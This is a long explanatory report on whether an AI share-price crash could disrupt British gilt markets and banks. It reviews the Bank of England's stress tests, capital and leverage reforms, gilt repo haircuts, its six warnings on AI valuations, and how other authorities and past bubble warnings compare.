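Something close to this happened during the share crash of March 2020. At first investors bought US government bonds for safety, and the ten-year yield fell to about 0.5% on 9 March. Then funds and companies around the world rushed to raise cash, and hedge funds closed basis trades. By 18 March the yield had more than doubled to about 1.2%, although shares were still falling. Central banks then bought huge amounts of bonds, and yields fell again. Yields were lower at the end of the crash than at the start, as is usual, so comparing only those two points hides the rise in mid-March.

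Britain's 2022 crisis began in the market for government bonds, or gilts. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and gilt yields jumped. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which used borrowed money to hold gilts. As prices fell, these funds faced margin calls and had to sell gilts, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying long-dated gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. This quick reversal suggests that forced selling, as well as the tax cuts, had pushed yields up.

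The spring of 2026 was a larger but slower test. By late March the war in the Middle East had raised ten-year yields by 0.74 percentage points in Britain, 0.47 in the United States and 0.43 in Germany. Two-year yields rose more, by a full point in Britain, because investors expected higher policy rates. Hedge funds had bet on lower short-term rates and sold to cut their losses. Their net gilt repo borrowing fell by £19 billion from its pre-war level to £74 billion by late March, then to around £60 billion by mid-April.

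The Bank of England compared this selling with the 2022 crisis.

| | Autumn 2022 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sellers | Pension funds and insurers | Hedge funds |
| Net gilt sales | About half as large as in 2026 | About twice as large as in 2022 |
| Time taken | One week | One month |
| Margin calls on non-banks' interest rate derivatives | Around £13 billion | Around £0.4 billion in the first days of the war |
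| Result | Market stopped working properly | Market kept working |

The 2022 sellers sold gilts about twice as fast as the hedge funds did in 2026. Buyers in 2022 had to take on risk more than three times as fast, because they were buying longer-dated gilts, which lose more value when yields rise. Measured by how much buyers would lose from a small rise in yields, the 2022 sales were 80% as large as those of 2026 but took about a quarter of the time.

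Insurers, pension funds and asset managers also helped the gilt market in 2026 by buying many of the gilts, and some hedge funds bought too. Money market funds, where companies and investors keep spare cash, helped by lending record amounts through repo. An AI crash would be less likely to disrupt the gilt market if these investors still had cash to buy gilts and lend.

But the spring was only a partial test, because the hedge funds mainly closed bets on short-term interest rates and seem to have kept most of their basis trades. Their net repo borrowing was back to around £85 billion by late June, though it declined somewhat between July and November. The losses also came from bonds rather than shares. In July 2026 many funds lost heavily on shares, and the Bank later found only limited spillovers between markets, which is some evidence against the link from shares to gilts, at least for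 losses of that size.

### The French sell-off

In the autumn of 2026, France had a large deficit, high debt and a parliament that seemed unable to reduce either. *Ce n'est pas la France qui quitte l'euro*, a blog post by Hybrid Economics (2026), reports that the gap between French and German two-year yields had widened to 70–80 basis points by 2 October, from about 20–30 a week or so earlier, and compares the move to the euro crisis.

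France and Germany share a central bank, so expected policy rates cannot explain the gap between their two-year bond yields. Investors must have wanted extra return for holding French debt, or some of them must have had to sell it.

Both probably happened. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund trade unwinds amplify French bond market rout* reports that hedge funds intensified the sell-off by closing crowded positions. In *Why is the French Debt Sell-Off so Bad?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) points out that France's political problems were already well known, but that foreign investors had bought a lot of French debt over the summer and were now selling it. Brooks blames the European Central Bank for encouraging them, because it had helped indebted countries before and investors expected it to rescue them again. The same investors had bought a lot of Italian and Spanish debt, which suggests that Italy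 and Spain could be vulnerable too.

The damage was limited, and little of it reached gilts. French repo markets stayed largely stable, according to Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off*, so most funds could presumably still borrow and did not all have to sell at once. Prices later steadied as oil became cheaper and the bad news from France paused, according to Hedgeweek's *European bond markets stabilise as hedge funds navigate French debt turmoil*.

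Government bond yields may not all move in the same direction in an AI crash. Frightened investors could buy German bonds and sell French ones, pushing German yields down and French yields up. This could happen even if the crash barely affected France's finances, because investors who had lost money on AI shares might become less willing to hold any risky asset.

### When would yields rise?

The direction of yields would depend mostly on what caused the crash. If AI companies earned less than investors had hoped, spending and inflation would weaken and central banks could cut rates. Yields would then probably fall, particularly on short-term bonds. Yields were high in 2026, so they had more room to fall than in 2020. But if another jump in energy prices started the crash, central banks might have to keep rates high or raise them, and bonds would offer little protection.

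The risk of a sudden jump in yields depends more on how fast funds sell bonds. In spring 2026 the market absorbed a month of heavy selling by hedge funds. It might not have absorbed the same sales in a week, especially if banks had cut their repo lending after losing money on loans to funds that owned AI shares. Such a jump would probably be brief, because central banks can buy bonds to calm the market, as they did in 2020 and 2022.

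A lasting rise in yields would be harder to stop. If investors doubted that a government could pay its debts, or thought it would let inflation erode them, central bank purchases of its bonds could increase the fear of inflation. A lasting rise would be most likely in a country that already had a large deficit, a lot of debt to refinance soon and no clear plan to raise taxes or cut spending. France was closer to this position in late 2026 than Britain, where expected policy rates explained most of the rise in yields.

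In the first days of a crash, the repo market might be more informative than yields. If hedge funds could still renew their loans easily, a rise in yields would more likely reflect worries about inflation or public debt. If lenders were pulling back, forced sales could push up yields even on the bonds of governments that investors trusted.

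## Could British banks withstand it, and what is the Bank doing?

Britain's largest banks would probably withstand an AI crash of the size the Bank of England modelled. British GDP fell less than half as much in that scenario as in the Bank's 2025 stress test, which the banks passed. The outcome would be harder to predict if hedge funds, credit funds and insurers also got into trouble, since banks lend to all of them. The Bank is trying to measure this risk, but it has not settled its reforms to leverage in financial markets and is loosening some of its rules for banks.

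### Why falling shares alone would not sink a bank

British banks mostly own mortgages, business loans and safe bonds. They own few shares, so a crash would hurt them mainly if it caused a recession and borrowers could not repay. This is the main reason the Bank thinks a shock to shares alone would be unlikely to threaten financial stability directly.

Regulators compare a bank's capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, with its risk-weighted assets. This total counts risky loans in full and safer ones only in part.

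Suppose a bank has £100 billion of mortgages with a risk weight of 20%, £30 billion of business loans with a weight of 100%, and £20 billion of gilts with a weight of zero. Its risk-weighted assets are £20 billion + £30 billion, or £50 billion. If it needs Tier 1 capital (the highest-quality kind) equal to 13% of its risk-weighted assets, it must have £6.5 billion.

A 45% fall in American shares costs this bank nothing directly. But suppose the recession that follows forces it to write off 5% of its business loans and 0.5% of its mortgages. It would lose £2 billion, leaving £4.5 billion of capital, or about 9% of its original risk-weighted assets. Its profits for the year would normally cover part of the loss. The bank would survive, though it might lend less for a while.

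### The tests that the banks passed

The Bank of England compared the economic damage from an AI crash with two earlier stress tests and found that both "encompassed" it. It did not publish an estimate of banks' losses in such a crash.

In the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test, the seven largest lenders (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK and Standard Chartered) worked out how they would cope with a severe global supply shock. Bank staff did the calculations themselves in the 2024 "desk-based" test, which had one version with rising interest rates and one with falling rates.

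| | AI scenario | 2025 test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Investors lose faith in AI profits | Global supply shock | Supply shock, or a slump in demand |
| UK GDP | 2.2 points lower | Falls 5% | Deep recession in both versions |
| Other shocks | US shares fall 45%; credit spreads rise 350 basis points | Unemployment reaches 8.5%; house prices fall 28%; Bank Rate rises to 8% | Large falls in asset prices |
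| Result for banks | No separate estimate | All seven pass | Banks resilient in both versions |

In the 2025 test, the banks' combined common equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio fell from about 14.5% to 11%. CET1 is the part of Tier 1 capital that consists of shareholders' funds. The Bank of England concluded that the banks could keep supporting growth even if conditions turned out much worse than expected. City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat* reported that the banks "breezed through" the test.

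The 2025 test is an imperfect guide to an AI crash because it included a sharp rise in interest rates. High rates make it harder for borrowers to repay, but they also tend to increase what banks earn on their loans. After an AI crash, central banks would probably cut rates, so banks would have less of this extra income to offset their losses. The weak-demand version of the 2024 test is closer to an AI crash in this respect, and the banks withstood that too.

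These results are good evidence that banks could survive the recession in the Bank's AI scenario. They are weaker evidence that banks could survive a panic in financial markets, because the Bank's comparison covers only the economic effects of the crash.

### How losses elsewhere could reach the banks

Randall Kroszner, an external member of the FPC and former Federal Reserve governor, told MPs in July that "ultimately, the risks always go back to the bank balance sheets." At the same Treasury Committee hearing, Nathanaël Benjamin said that banks were by far the largest providers of leverage to non-banks, including hedge funds and private markets.

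Some British banks had recently lost money this way. The Bank of England links their losses to the failures of First Brands, Tricolor and the mortgage lender Market Financial Solutions, which borrowed from banks and non-banks. High debt, weak lending standards and opaque structures contributed to all three failures, and may have helped hide alleged fraud. Stephen Blyth thought the losses suggested that people could understand the links between private credit and banks better.

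Bank staff have also found that hedge funds from offshore financial centres are more likely to default than other non-banks active in British markets. The risk is greatest among funds linked to the Cayman Islands. The estimates come from commercial banks' own models, so those banks already have some idea of this danger.

The tests do cover some of these links. The 2025 test included stress on banks' loans to investment funds. Andrew Bailey told MPs that the Bank also assumes in its tests that significant risk transfers "do not work properly". In these deals, a bank pays an investor to bear part of the losses on a group of loans. The bank is fairly safe if the investor hands over the money at the start, but if the investor only promises to pay, the bank could still bear the losses in a crisis. The PRA has to approve each deal.

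Firms' reactions to one another are harder to test. If several banks protected themselves by lending less to hedge funds, each could pass its own test while together they made the crash worse. The Bank therefore also runs system-wide exploratory scenarios, which ask banks and non-banks how they would respond to the same crisis and combine their answers. The exercise in which banks said they would shorten their repo loans was one of these.

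### The private markets exercise

In December 2025 the Bank launched its second system-wide exercise, which covers private equity and private credit. Private equity funds buy whole companies, often with a lot of borrowed money. The Bank wants to know how these funds and their lenders would behave in a severe global downturn, and whether British companies could still get finance.

Forty-six institutions are taking part voluntarily, including banks, institutional investors and 17 private fund managers. In recent years these managers have accounted for about a third of British private equity buyouts and half of British private credit. Benjamin told MPs that all the major firms had agreed to take part, although many have their headquarters abroad.

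By July the Bank had collected data on more than 520 British companies with combined annual revenue of over £230 billion. The median company had debts of about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. At that ratio, a company earning £10 million would owe £60 million and, at 9% interest, pay £5.4 million a year. If it had to refinance when credit spreads were 3.5 percentage points higher, it would pay £7.5 million. If its earnings also fell by a quarter, to £7.5 million, the interest would use up all of them.

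Few of these companies would face this problem immediately, because only about 5% of the private credit debt matures by the end of 2027. But half of the loans mature by 2030.

The data on funds are fairly reassuring. Around half the funds seemed to borrow little or nothing against their investments, and most funds with British assets do not let investors withdraw money early. Private credit funds are somewhat more vulnerable to withdrawals, because those holding just under a quarter of the British private credit in the data let investors ask for their money back at regular intervals.

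These facts describe the starting position, not the results of a stress test. The firms still had to work out how the Bank's scenario would affect them and what they would do. The Bank plans to publish interim findings after the first round and a final report in the first half of 2027.

The exercise will also miss much of the lending to AI companies. It concentrates on British companies and largely leaves out venture capital, commercial property, infrastructure and some lending against assets, which are common ways to finance AI developers and data centres. It should show how private credit funds would treat other borrowers after a shock, but not who would lose money if an American data centre went unused.

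### What the Bank can do

The FPC has no tool that sets share prices, so its measures aim to limit the damage from a crash.

The FPC's main tool for banks is the countercyclical capital buffer, which it has held at 2%. For the bank in the example, the buffer is £1 billion of the £6.5 billion. If a crash came and the FPC cut the buffer to zero, the bank could lose £1 billion and still meet its requirements. If it had no losses, it could make about £9 billion of new business loans without raising more capital. The FPC cut the buffer to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

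The FPC thinks risks have increased but has not raised the buffer. It regards 2% as the right level for ordinary times, and in December 2025 it pointed out that British households and companies had little debt by historical standards. A higher buffer would also be a poor defence against AI risks in particular. The buffer applies to banks' British lending, so raising it would do little to discourage loans to foreign hedge funds, and banks normally have a year to meet an increase.

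The Bank has more direct plans for the gilt repo market. When a hedge fund borrows against gilts, the lender can lend slightly less than they are worth. The difference is called a haircut, and it limits how much the fund can buy:

largest position = fund's own money ÷ haircut

A fund with £1 million can build up a position of £50 million if the haircut is 2%, £100 million if it is 1%, and any size if there is no haircut. Lenders often ask for no haircut. Bailey told MPs that they then tend to demand extra security when markets become volatile, which is when funds find it hardest to provide.

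In September 2025 the Bank published a discussion paper that considered minimum haircuts and wider use of central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between borrower and lender and collects security from both. The industry's responses were mixed, with some firms arguing that minimum haircuts would raise funding costs and make gilts harder to trade. Blyth, who used to trade repo, called this "a very effective lobbying argument" and thought hedge funds would simply earn slightly lower returns.

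He may be too optimistic about this. Suppose a fund makes £1 million a year, after interest, on £1 billion of gilts. A 1% haircut means it needs £10 million of its own money, so it earns 10%. A 2% haircut doubles the money it needs and halves its return to 5%. Some funds might then buy fewer gilts, and the government would have to find other buyers. But the funds that cut back would be the ones most likely to sell in a crisis, so losing some of their demand may be worth a small increase in the government's borrowing costs.

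In July, Benjamin said that doing nothing was "not really an option", but told MPs to expect an update in the fourth quarter rather than new measures. The Bank has an emergency facility, which opened for applications in January 2025. It can lend cash against gilts to insurers, pension funds and LDI funds when the gilt market is in serious trouble, which should stop some of them from having to sell. It does not lend to hedge funds, which have become the most prominent leveraged investors in gilts.

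The Bank's policy on AI itself is mostly to watch and advise. It plans to monitor whether companies can build enough data centres, how investors pay for them, what AI systems can do, and how quickly people adopt them. It told financial firms to understand "the size, concentration, and interconnections of their exposures", and to check whether their models miss new links between industries such as technology and utilities. The advice is sensible but does not limit how much anyone can lend to AI companies.

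### Is the Bank loosening its rules at the wrong time?

Critics mainly fault the Bank for relaxing its rules while warning of growing danger. In December 2025 the FPC said risks had increased during the year and, in the same document, cut its benchmark for Tier 1 capital from around 14% of risk-weighted assets to around 13%. In July 2026 it again warned of risks while proposing a looser leverage ratio (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*).

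The leverage ratio matters most for banks with safe-looking assets, because it ignores risk weights. The bank in the example has assets of £150 billion, so a minimum of 3.25% requires about £4.9 billion. That is less than the £6.5 billion it already needs, so the leverage ratio makes no difference. But if all its assets were mortgages, its risk-weighted assets would be £30 billion and the 13% requirement only £3.9 billion. The leverage ratio would then set its capital requirement, as it did for three of the seven largest banks, according to FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements*.

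Loans to hedge funds also tend to have low risk weights, because the funds put up gilts or shares as security. A looser leverage ratio therefore makes it easier for banks to lend to the investors whose borrowing worries the FPC, as the Committee acknowledged in September.

The July plan would lower the requirement by about 0.2 percentage points overall. Most, but not all, FPC members thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Blyth said all members wanted to correct an anomaly from 2019, when a change to the countercyclical buffer mistakenly raised the leverage requirement for large domestic lenders. They disagreed about a smaller reduction for other banks, which might use it to lend more to investors in financial markets.

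Bailey told MPs that the FPC would study this risk before it finalised the changes. The FPC estimates that the changes would give large trading banks 5% more leverage capacity. If banks' equity lending to hedge funds grew by the same percentage, the increase would be an eighth of the 40% growth in the year before the July report. The reform would therefore slightly worsen a problem that already exists.

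The Bank replies that the leverage ratio is the wrong tool for controlling hedge funds. Kroszner did not think a change of 0.2 points would noticeably affect how much banks could lend to them. Blyth pointed out that a fund can borrow without limit if its lender asks for no haircut, whatever the bank's leverage ratio. Bailey preferred to deal with the problem through market rules, but admitted "we have to land that".

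This is a good argument about gilts but a less convincing one about AI shares, because haircuts on gilt repo would not limit the loans that hedge funds use to buy shares. The Bank proposes to loosen a rule that slightly restrains those loans, and its most developed replacement covers only gilt repo.

### Is 13% enough?

The FPC said it lowered its capital benchmark because banks' assets had become less risky on average, some banks had become less important to the system, and regulators were measuring risk better. The international Basel 3.1 rules, which take effect in January 2027, should improve measurement further and let the PRA reduce some extra requirements by about half a percentage point.

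The Bank of England's own analysis left little room for further cuts to capital requirements. The Bank estimated that 13% was towards the lower end of the range that would do most for long-term growth, and also towards the lower end of academic estimates. According to Blyth, academics and bank analysts in particular had told the Bank that requirements should be higher.

Most of the lobbying was for lower capital requirements. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, claimed the rules had led the industry to build up as much as £54 billion of extra capital, City AM reported. John Glen, a Conservative MP, told the Treasury Committee that large banks still faced an effective requirement of about 14.25%, and that some of them put their disadvantage against American rivals at 1.9 percentage points. Bailey replied that Basel 3.1 would reduce the 14.25% figure, and that some banks had higher requirements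 because they managed risk badly. "They should get their act together," he said. Kroszner thought comparisons with America relied more on judgement than on exact measurement.

Bailey also rejected the "lump of capital" argument that banks have a fixed amount of capital and can lend more only if regulators require less. He said banks were earning more than their investors required, so they could lend more by keeping some of their profits. This is a strong argument against large cuts to capital requirements, but it also weakens the case for the Bank's own smaller cuts, because if banks can already lend more, lower requirements may not persuade them to.

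The government wanted the Bank to go further. On 28 October HM Treasury asked the FPC to deliver its reforms as quickly as possible and to deal with overlapping requirements on domestic lending. A month later the FPC proposed to deal with the overlaps, although the Treasury's letter shows that the FPC had already identified them.

The November proposals were fairly modest, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026).

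| Requirement | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Average Tier 1 requirement for large domestic lenders | From 13.6% to 13% |
| The same change across all major banks | About 0.3 points lower |
| Combined effect with the leverage reforms, in normal times | About 0.5 points lower |
| Minimum leverage ratio | From 3.25% to 3%, plus a new buffer of 0.25% |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Stays at 2% |

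The change to the minimum leverage ratio would keep the total requirement at 3.25% in normal times, but split it into a 3% minimum and a new 0.25% buffer that regulators could release in a crisis. Banks are often reluctant to use their buffers, partly because they may then face limits on dividends. The FPC wants more of their capital to be releasable so that they feel able to keep lending. It eventually hopes to replace the various buffers with a single one, which would need international agreement.

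The Bank estimated that its reforms could give banks room for another £175 billion of lending, but banks could pay the freed capital to shareholders instead. The evidence on which they would choose is mixed. In the third quarter of 2026, lending to British households and businesses was 9% higher than a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). In the same quarter, the major banks returned £9.2 billion to shareholders.

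If the banks paid out the full half point, the losses in the 2025 stress test would have taken their combined CET1 ratio to about 10.5% instead of 11%. They would be somewhat less safe but still strong. The FPC seems to think it is close to the limit of how far it can safely cut requirements, and warned that "reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability". Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that one of the FPC's concerns was that investors might lose confidence in banks more quickly after losses, which would make loans more expensive for households and businesses.

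Most of these changes will come too late to affect how banks cope with a crash in the next few months, because further consultations will run into the first half of 2027. The FPC will also consider them when it sets the pass marks for its next stress test, which begins in the first quarter of 2027. If it lowers those marks, a pass in that test will be slightly less reassuring than the one in 2025.

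## How have such warnings fared, and who disagrees?

Between October 2025 and November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee published six warnings that covered AI shares. Anyone who sold AI shares after the first warning would have missed large gains. The Committee's warnings about debt were more accurate, as AI companies borrowed much more and indebted investors made some price falls worse. By early December 2026 there was little evidence for its larger fear, that a fall in AI shares would spread to other markets.

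### Six warnings in fourteen months

| Warning | AI share prices | Main addition | What shares did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Appear stretched" | Record weight of a few companies in American indices | By 2 December Nvidia was down about 4% and the S&P 500 up about 2% |
| December 2025 | "Materially stretched" | Fast-growing AI debt | Hyperscalers fell early in 2026, but chip shares rose 97% between January and 25 June |
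| April 2026 | "Particularly stretched" | War in the Middle East | Chip shares climbed to a record on 22 June |
| July 2026 | "More stretched" on some measures | Borrowing to buy shares | By 29 July chip shares were about 29% below their record, and then partly recovered |
| September 2026 | Could fall more sharply than in July | Closer links between weaknesses | The S&P 500 was up 13.3% for the year on 21 October, but AI shares fell heavily in November |
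| November 2026 | Still high despite recent falls | Complex, circular financing | Too early to tell |

The first warning, in October 2025, was mostly about prices and concentration. The Bank of England reported that the five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, more than at any time in 50 years. In December it said debt made this more dangerous because lenders might also lose money if AI shares fell. In opening remarks that month, the Bank of England (2025) called the AI sector "a particular hot spot".

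By April investors had already sold hyperscalers' shares once that year because they doubted the returns would justify the spending. The Bank of England cited this as an example of the risk. It added that the war could make matters worse, since data centres and the factories that supply them use a lot of energy. In July the Bank acknowledged that good profits explained part of the rise in share prices, but reported a substantial increase in borrowing to buy shares.

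The warnings shifted from prices to debt, leverage and links slightly less neatly than a summary suggests. In April the Committee was already warning that several weaknesses could give way at the same time, though it mainly blamed the war. In November the Bank of England also blamed AI financing, which it said was making stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another.

The statements about debt have held up well. On the Bank's estimate, the hyperscalers' AI-related bond issuance more than doubled in 2026. The July warning about leverage also looks sound. According to Morningstar, the Bank found in November that hedge funds had amplified recent market moves by cutting their borrowing. But according to the same report, there was little effect on wider markets. This doesn't refute the Committee, which had said only that shocks could spread, but three large swings in AI shares in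 one year were some test of that claim.

The Committee's warnings about valuations are harder to judge, because "stretched" has no agreed threshold. The adverbs it put before the word grew stronger between October 2025 and April 2026. Yet the S&P 500 traded at 25 times expected profit in October 2025, according to the Bank, and 17.7 times in early November 2026, according to another source that may calculate the ratio differently.

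### October to early December 2026

The S&P 500 stood at 7,573 on 3 November, according to Financial News. That was about 13% above its level on 2 October 2025, when the Committee met to agree its first warning. Ignoring dividends and interest, an investor who sold on 2 October and kept the cash would come out ahead only if the index fell by more than 11% from its 3 November level.

On 9 November Andrew Bailey gave a lecture at Zurich University titled *Central Bank independence in today's world*. AI was only one of its subjects. He described several ways investors could be wrong about AI but did not say there was a bubble. "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science," he said, according to EconoTimes. He also thought that AI investment was helping the British economy, particularly business services, and that fading memories of the financial crisis were adding to pressure for looser regulation.

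Bailey's own view had changed less than the Committee's. A year earlier, Reuters' *BoE's Bailey* (2025) reported him as saying that AI would probably raise productivity a great deal but that there could still be a bubble. He was unsure about the returns, not the technology's potential. In City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI*, he said investors might make either of two mistakes. They might price every company as a winner, or they "could overvalue the whole thing", which would hurt someone who owned the entire sector.

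The day after the Zurich lecture, Breeden told a conference in London that the recent sell-off in AI shares seemed orderly and so was not a pressing problem. She said the Bank should not necessarily worry about lower prices for AI companies' shares and debt. This is consistent with the Committee's focus on the financial system rather than on share prices.

The following week tested her view, when the Nasdaq Composite lost $4 trillion in swings led by Nvidia, but little of the damage spread to other markets. In its report of 26 November, the Bank described "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn. This differs from a bubble that inflates steadily and then bursts.

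After these falls, the Bank of England still considered AI valuations high and dependent on profits not yet earned. In early December the bad news was mostly about software companies such as Salesforce.

### Do other authorities agree?

The European Central Bank (ECB) holds views close to the Committee's on both prices and financing. In November the ECB wrote that current valuations rest on "very ambitious earnings expectations". It also thought that circular deals made it hard to measure the real demand for AI. The Federal Reserve's stability report of 13 November reportedly attributed high share valuations partly to enthusiasm for AI, although worries about companies' spending and borrowing plans had tempered that enthusiasm.

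The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published a bulletin on financing the AI boom in January 2026. It found that private lenders were charging AI companies roughly the same credit spreads as other borrowers, while shareholders were paying very high prices in the hope of exceptional growth. Exceptional growth normally comes with exceptional risk, so the BIS suspected that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating future profits.

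The authorities differ more over where the damage would appear. The Bank of England emphasises the risk that hedge funds might sell government bonds after losing money on shares. The ECB is more concerned that losses at funds and other non-banks would reach the banks. The Fed has concentrated on guarantees and leases that do not appear as debt, and found hedge fund leverage at its highest since its data began in 2013. The IMF was less worried, seeing an AI correction as a threat mainly if other weaknesses amplified it.

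People in American markets seem to share some of that calm. When the Federal Reserve surveyed them in September and October, before November's turmoil at Nvidia, they mentioned AI more often than any other risk, but thought cyberattacks and unsustainable public debt would have the worst consequences. People can mention a risk often because they think it is likely, even if few expect a catastrophe.

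Agreement between central banks is also weaker evidence than it seems. They use much of the same data, talk to the same large banks and discuss their views with each other. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. If central banks have all misjudged how quickly AI will earn money, they have probably done so for the same reasons.

Central banks can also affect AI shares directly through interest rates. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that some Fed officials floated a half-point rise for December. Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, told a conference in October that AI was raising demand before it raised supply. He saw the resulting pressure on prices as one reason for the Fed to tighten policy. The AI boom may therefore be contributing to higher interest rates,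 which could help to end it.

### Are such warnings always too early?

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave the most famous such warning in a speech on 5 December 1996. He asked "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", and did not claim to have the answer. Share prices dipped the next day and then resumed their rise. The Fed raised interest rates once, by a quarter of a point, the following March.

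| Index | Day of the speech | Peak in March 2000 | Low in October 2002 | Low compared with day of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 744 | 1,527 | 777 | 4% higher |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1,300 | 5,049 | 1,114 | 14% lower |

An investor who held the whole American market after Greenspan's speech was still slightly ahead at the bottom of the dot-com crash, even before dividends. The S&P 500 did not close below its level on the day of the speech until February 2009, during a quite different crisis. The speech would have been poor advice to sell the whole market. It was more accurate about technology shares, although their prices almost quadrupled over more than three years before they fell.

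The Committee's December 2025 warning has a similar record so far. Chip shares rose so much in the first half of 2026 that even at their July low they were about 45% above their level at the start of the year.

Some research suggests that people can recognise the danger of a crash without being able to predict when it will come. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), the economists Greenwood, Shleifer and You identified 40 cases since 1926 in which an American industry's shares had doubled within two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by at least 40% within two years. But selling immediately was not reliably profitable, because prices typically rose by another 30% over about six months before they peaked, and the industries that did not crash often went on to do well.

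Chip shares almost doubled in the first half of 2026 alone. If they behave like the industries in that study, the chance of a crash, defined as a 40% fall, by mid-2028 is about one in two. This estimate is rough because the study had only 40 cases, and several came from the same booms. July's fall would not count as a crash by this definition.

*Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports* (2021), by Correa, Garud and colleagues, measured how often reports from 30 countries used negative rather than positive words between 2005 and 2015. When the balance shifted towards negative words by one percentage point of the text, the probability of a banking crisis rose by 29 percentage points. However, the global financial crisis dominates that period, and the study examined banking crises rather than falls in share prices.

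Reports have also failed by being too reassuring. The Bank of England's April 2007 stability report identified growing leverage and unusually small rewards for taking risk, both of which mattered later, but still called the British financial system highly resilient. Five months later, depositors were queuing to withdraw their money from the mortgage lender Northern Rock. The 2026 reports' statements about resilience may therefore deserve some scepticism too.

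The Committee's record on AI is too short to tell us much. Suppose one person thinks the chance of a severe crash is 20% a year and another thinks it is 5%. The first should see a 77% chance of 14 months passing without a crash, and the second a 94% chance. Someone who began by giving both views equal weight should now favour the second by only 55% to 45%.

### Preparing for a crash without knowing the date

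The Committee's defenders would say that Greenspan's critics are wrong to judge a warning by its timing. An investor needs to know when to sell, but a bank can hold more capital, or a fund keep more cash, without knowing when a crash will come. Yicai reports that Jacob Frenkel, a former governor of the Bank of Israel, made this argument in October with a story about firefighters. Their boss finds them playing cards at the station and sacks them for doing nothing, and then a fire breaks out.

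Whether preparing for a crash is worthwhile depends on what the preparation costs. The crash in the Bank's scenario would cost Britain about £65 billion of output. If such a crash has a 5% chance of happening each year, and preparation would halve the loss, preparing saves about £1.6 billion a year on average. That would justify spending £1 billion a year, but not £3 billion. Even if the spending is justified, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a crash, and many people will then conclude that the money was wasted.

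Preparation may matter more than it used to. Klaas Knot, a former head of the Dutch central bank, pointed out at the same event that earlier crises among non-banks happened when monetary policy was very loose, so central banks could buy bonds without contradicting their other aims. With inflation above target, they would have to be more careful about supplying money in an emergency.

But a warning only prepares people who act on it. Hedge funds' borrowing from prime brokers grew by around 40% in the year before the July report. The Committee published three warnings about AI valuations during that year, but hedge funds as a group evidently did not borrow less in response. Pension-related funds did become safer after the 2022 gilt crisis, but regulators had required them to keep larger reserves.

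This is a more serious criticism than bad timing. The Committee can justify early warnings if they lead to stronger banks and funds, but the clearest improvements in resilience have come from binding rules. Kohn complained that central banks, at least in the United States, get the blame when something goes wrong but lack the tools to prepare for it. Warnings can still help by making the case for new rules, such as the Bank's possible limits on borrowing in the gilt market, though that benefit depends on the Bank introducing them.

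### Have people underestimated AI?

Many forecasts of AI progress have been too low, which is a reason to doubt that investors in 2026 were too optimistic. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the chance at 2.3% on average, and AI specialists put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

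Revenue forecasts have also been too low. AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public, surveyed forecasters around the start of 2025. Their median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning revenue at a rate of about $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about $30 billion. Stock market analysts also had to raise their forecasts for American profits by about a third during 2026.

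A committee whose job is to look for risks could easily miss this, because its members hear a great deal about what might go wrong and nobody blames them if profits are better than expected. They did acknowledge in October 2025 that AI valuations faced "both downside and upside risks". Frenkel, despite his story about firefighters, also said the world economy had done better over the past two years than he and his colleagues had feared. He said people now credited AI whenever a gloomy forecast failed, and he wanted to understand how it had helped before relying on that explanation.

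Past underestimates do not show that shares are cheap, because investors can learn from them too. If investors now expect AI to beat the official forecasts, share prices already include some of that success. Higher revenue also does not guarantee profit, because AI is expensive to run.

Faster progress could hurt some of the companies that investors most associate with AI. In October 2025 the Committee listed conceptual breakthroughs among the threats to valuations, because they could change how much infrastructure powerful models need. If a new method let companies train and run the same models on a tenth of the chips, AI might spread faster than optimists expect. But unless demand for AI grew tenfold, chipmakers would sell fewer chips, and some lenders would be left with data centres that nobody needed.
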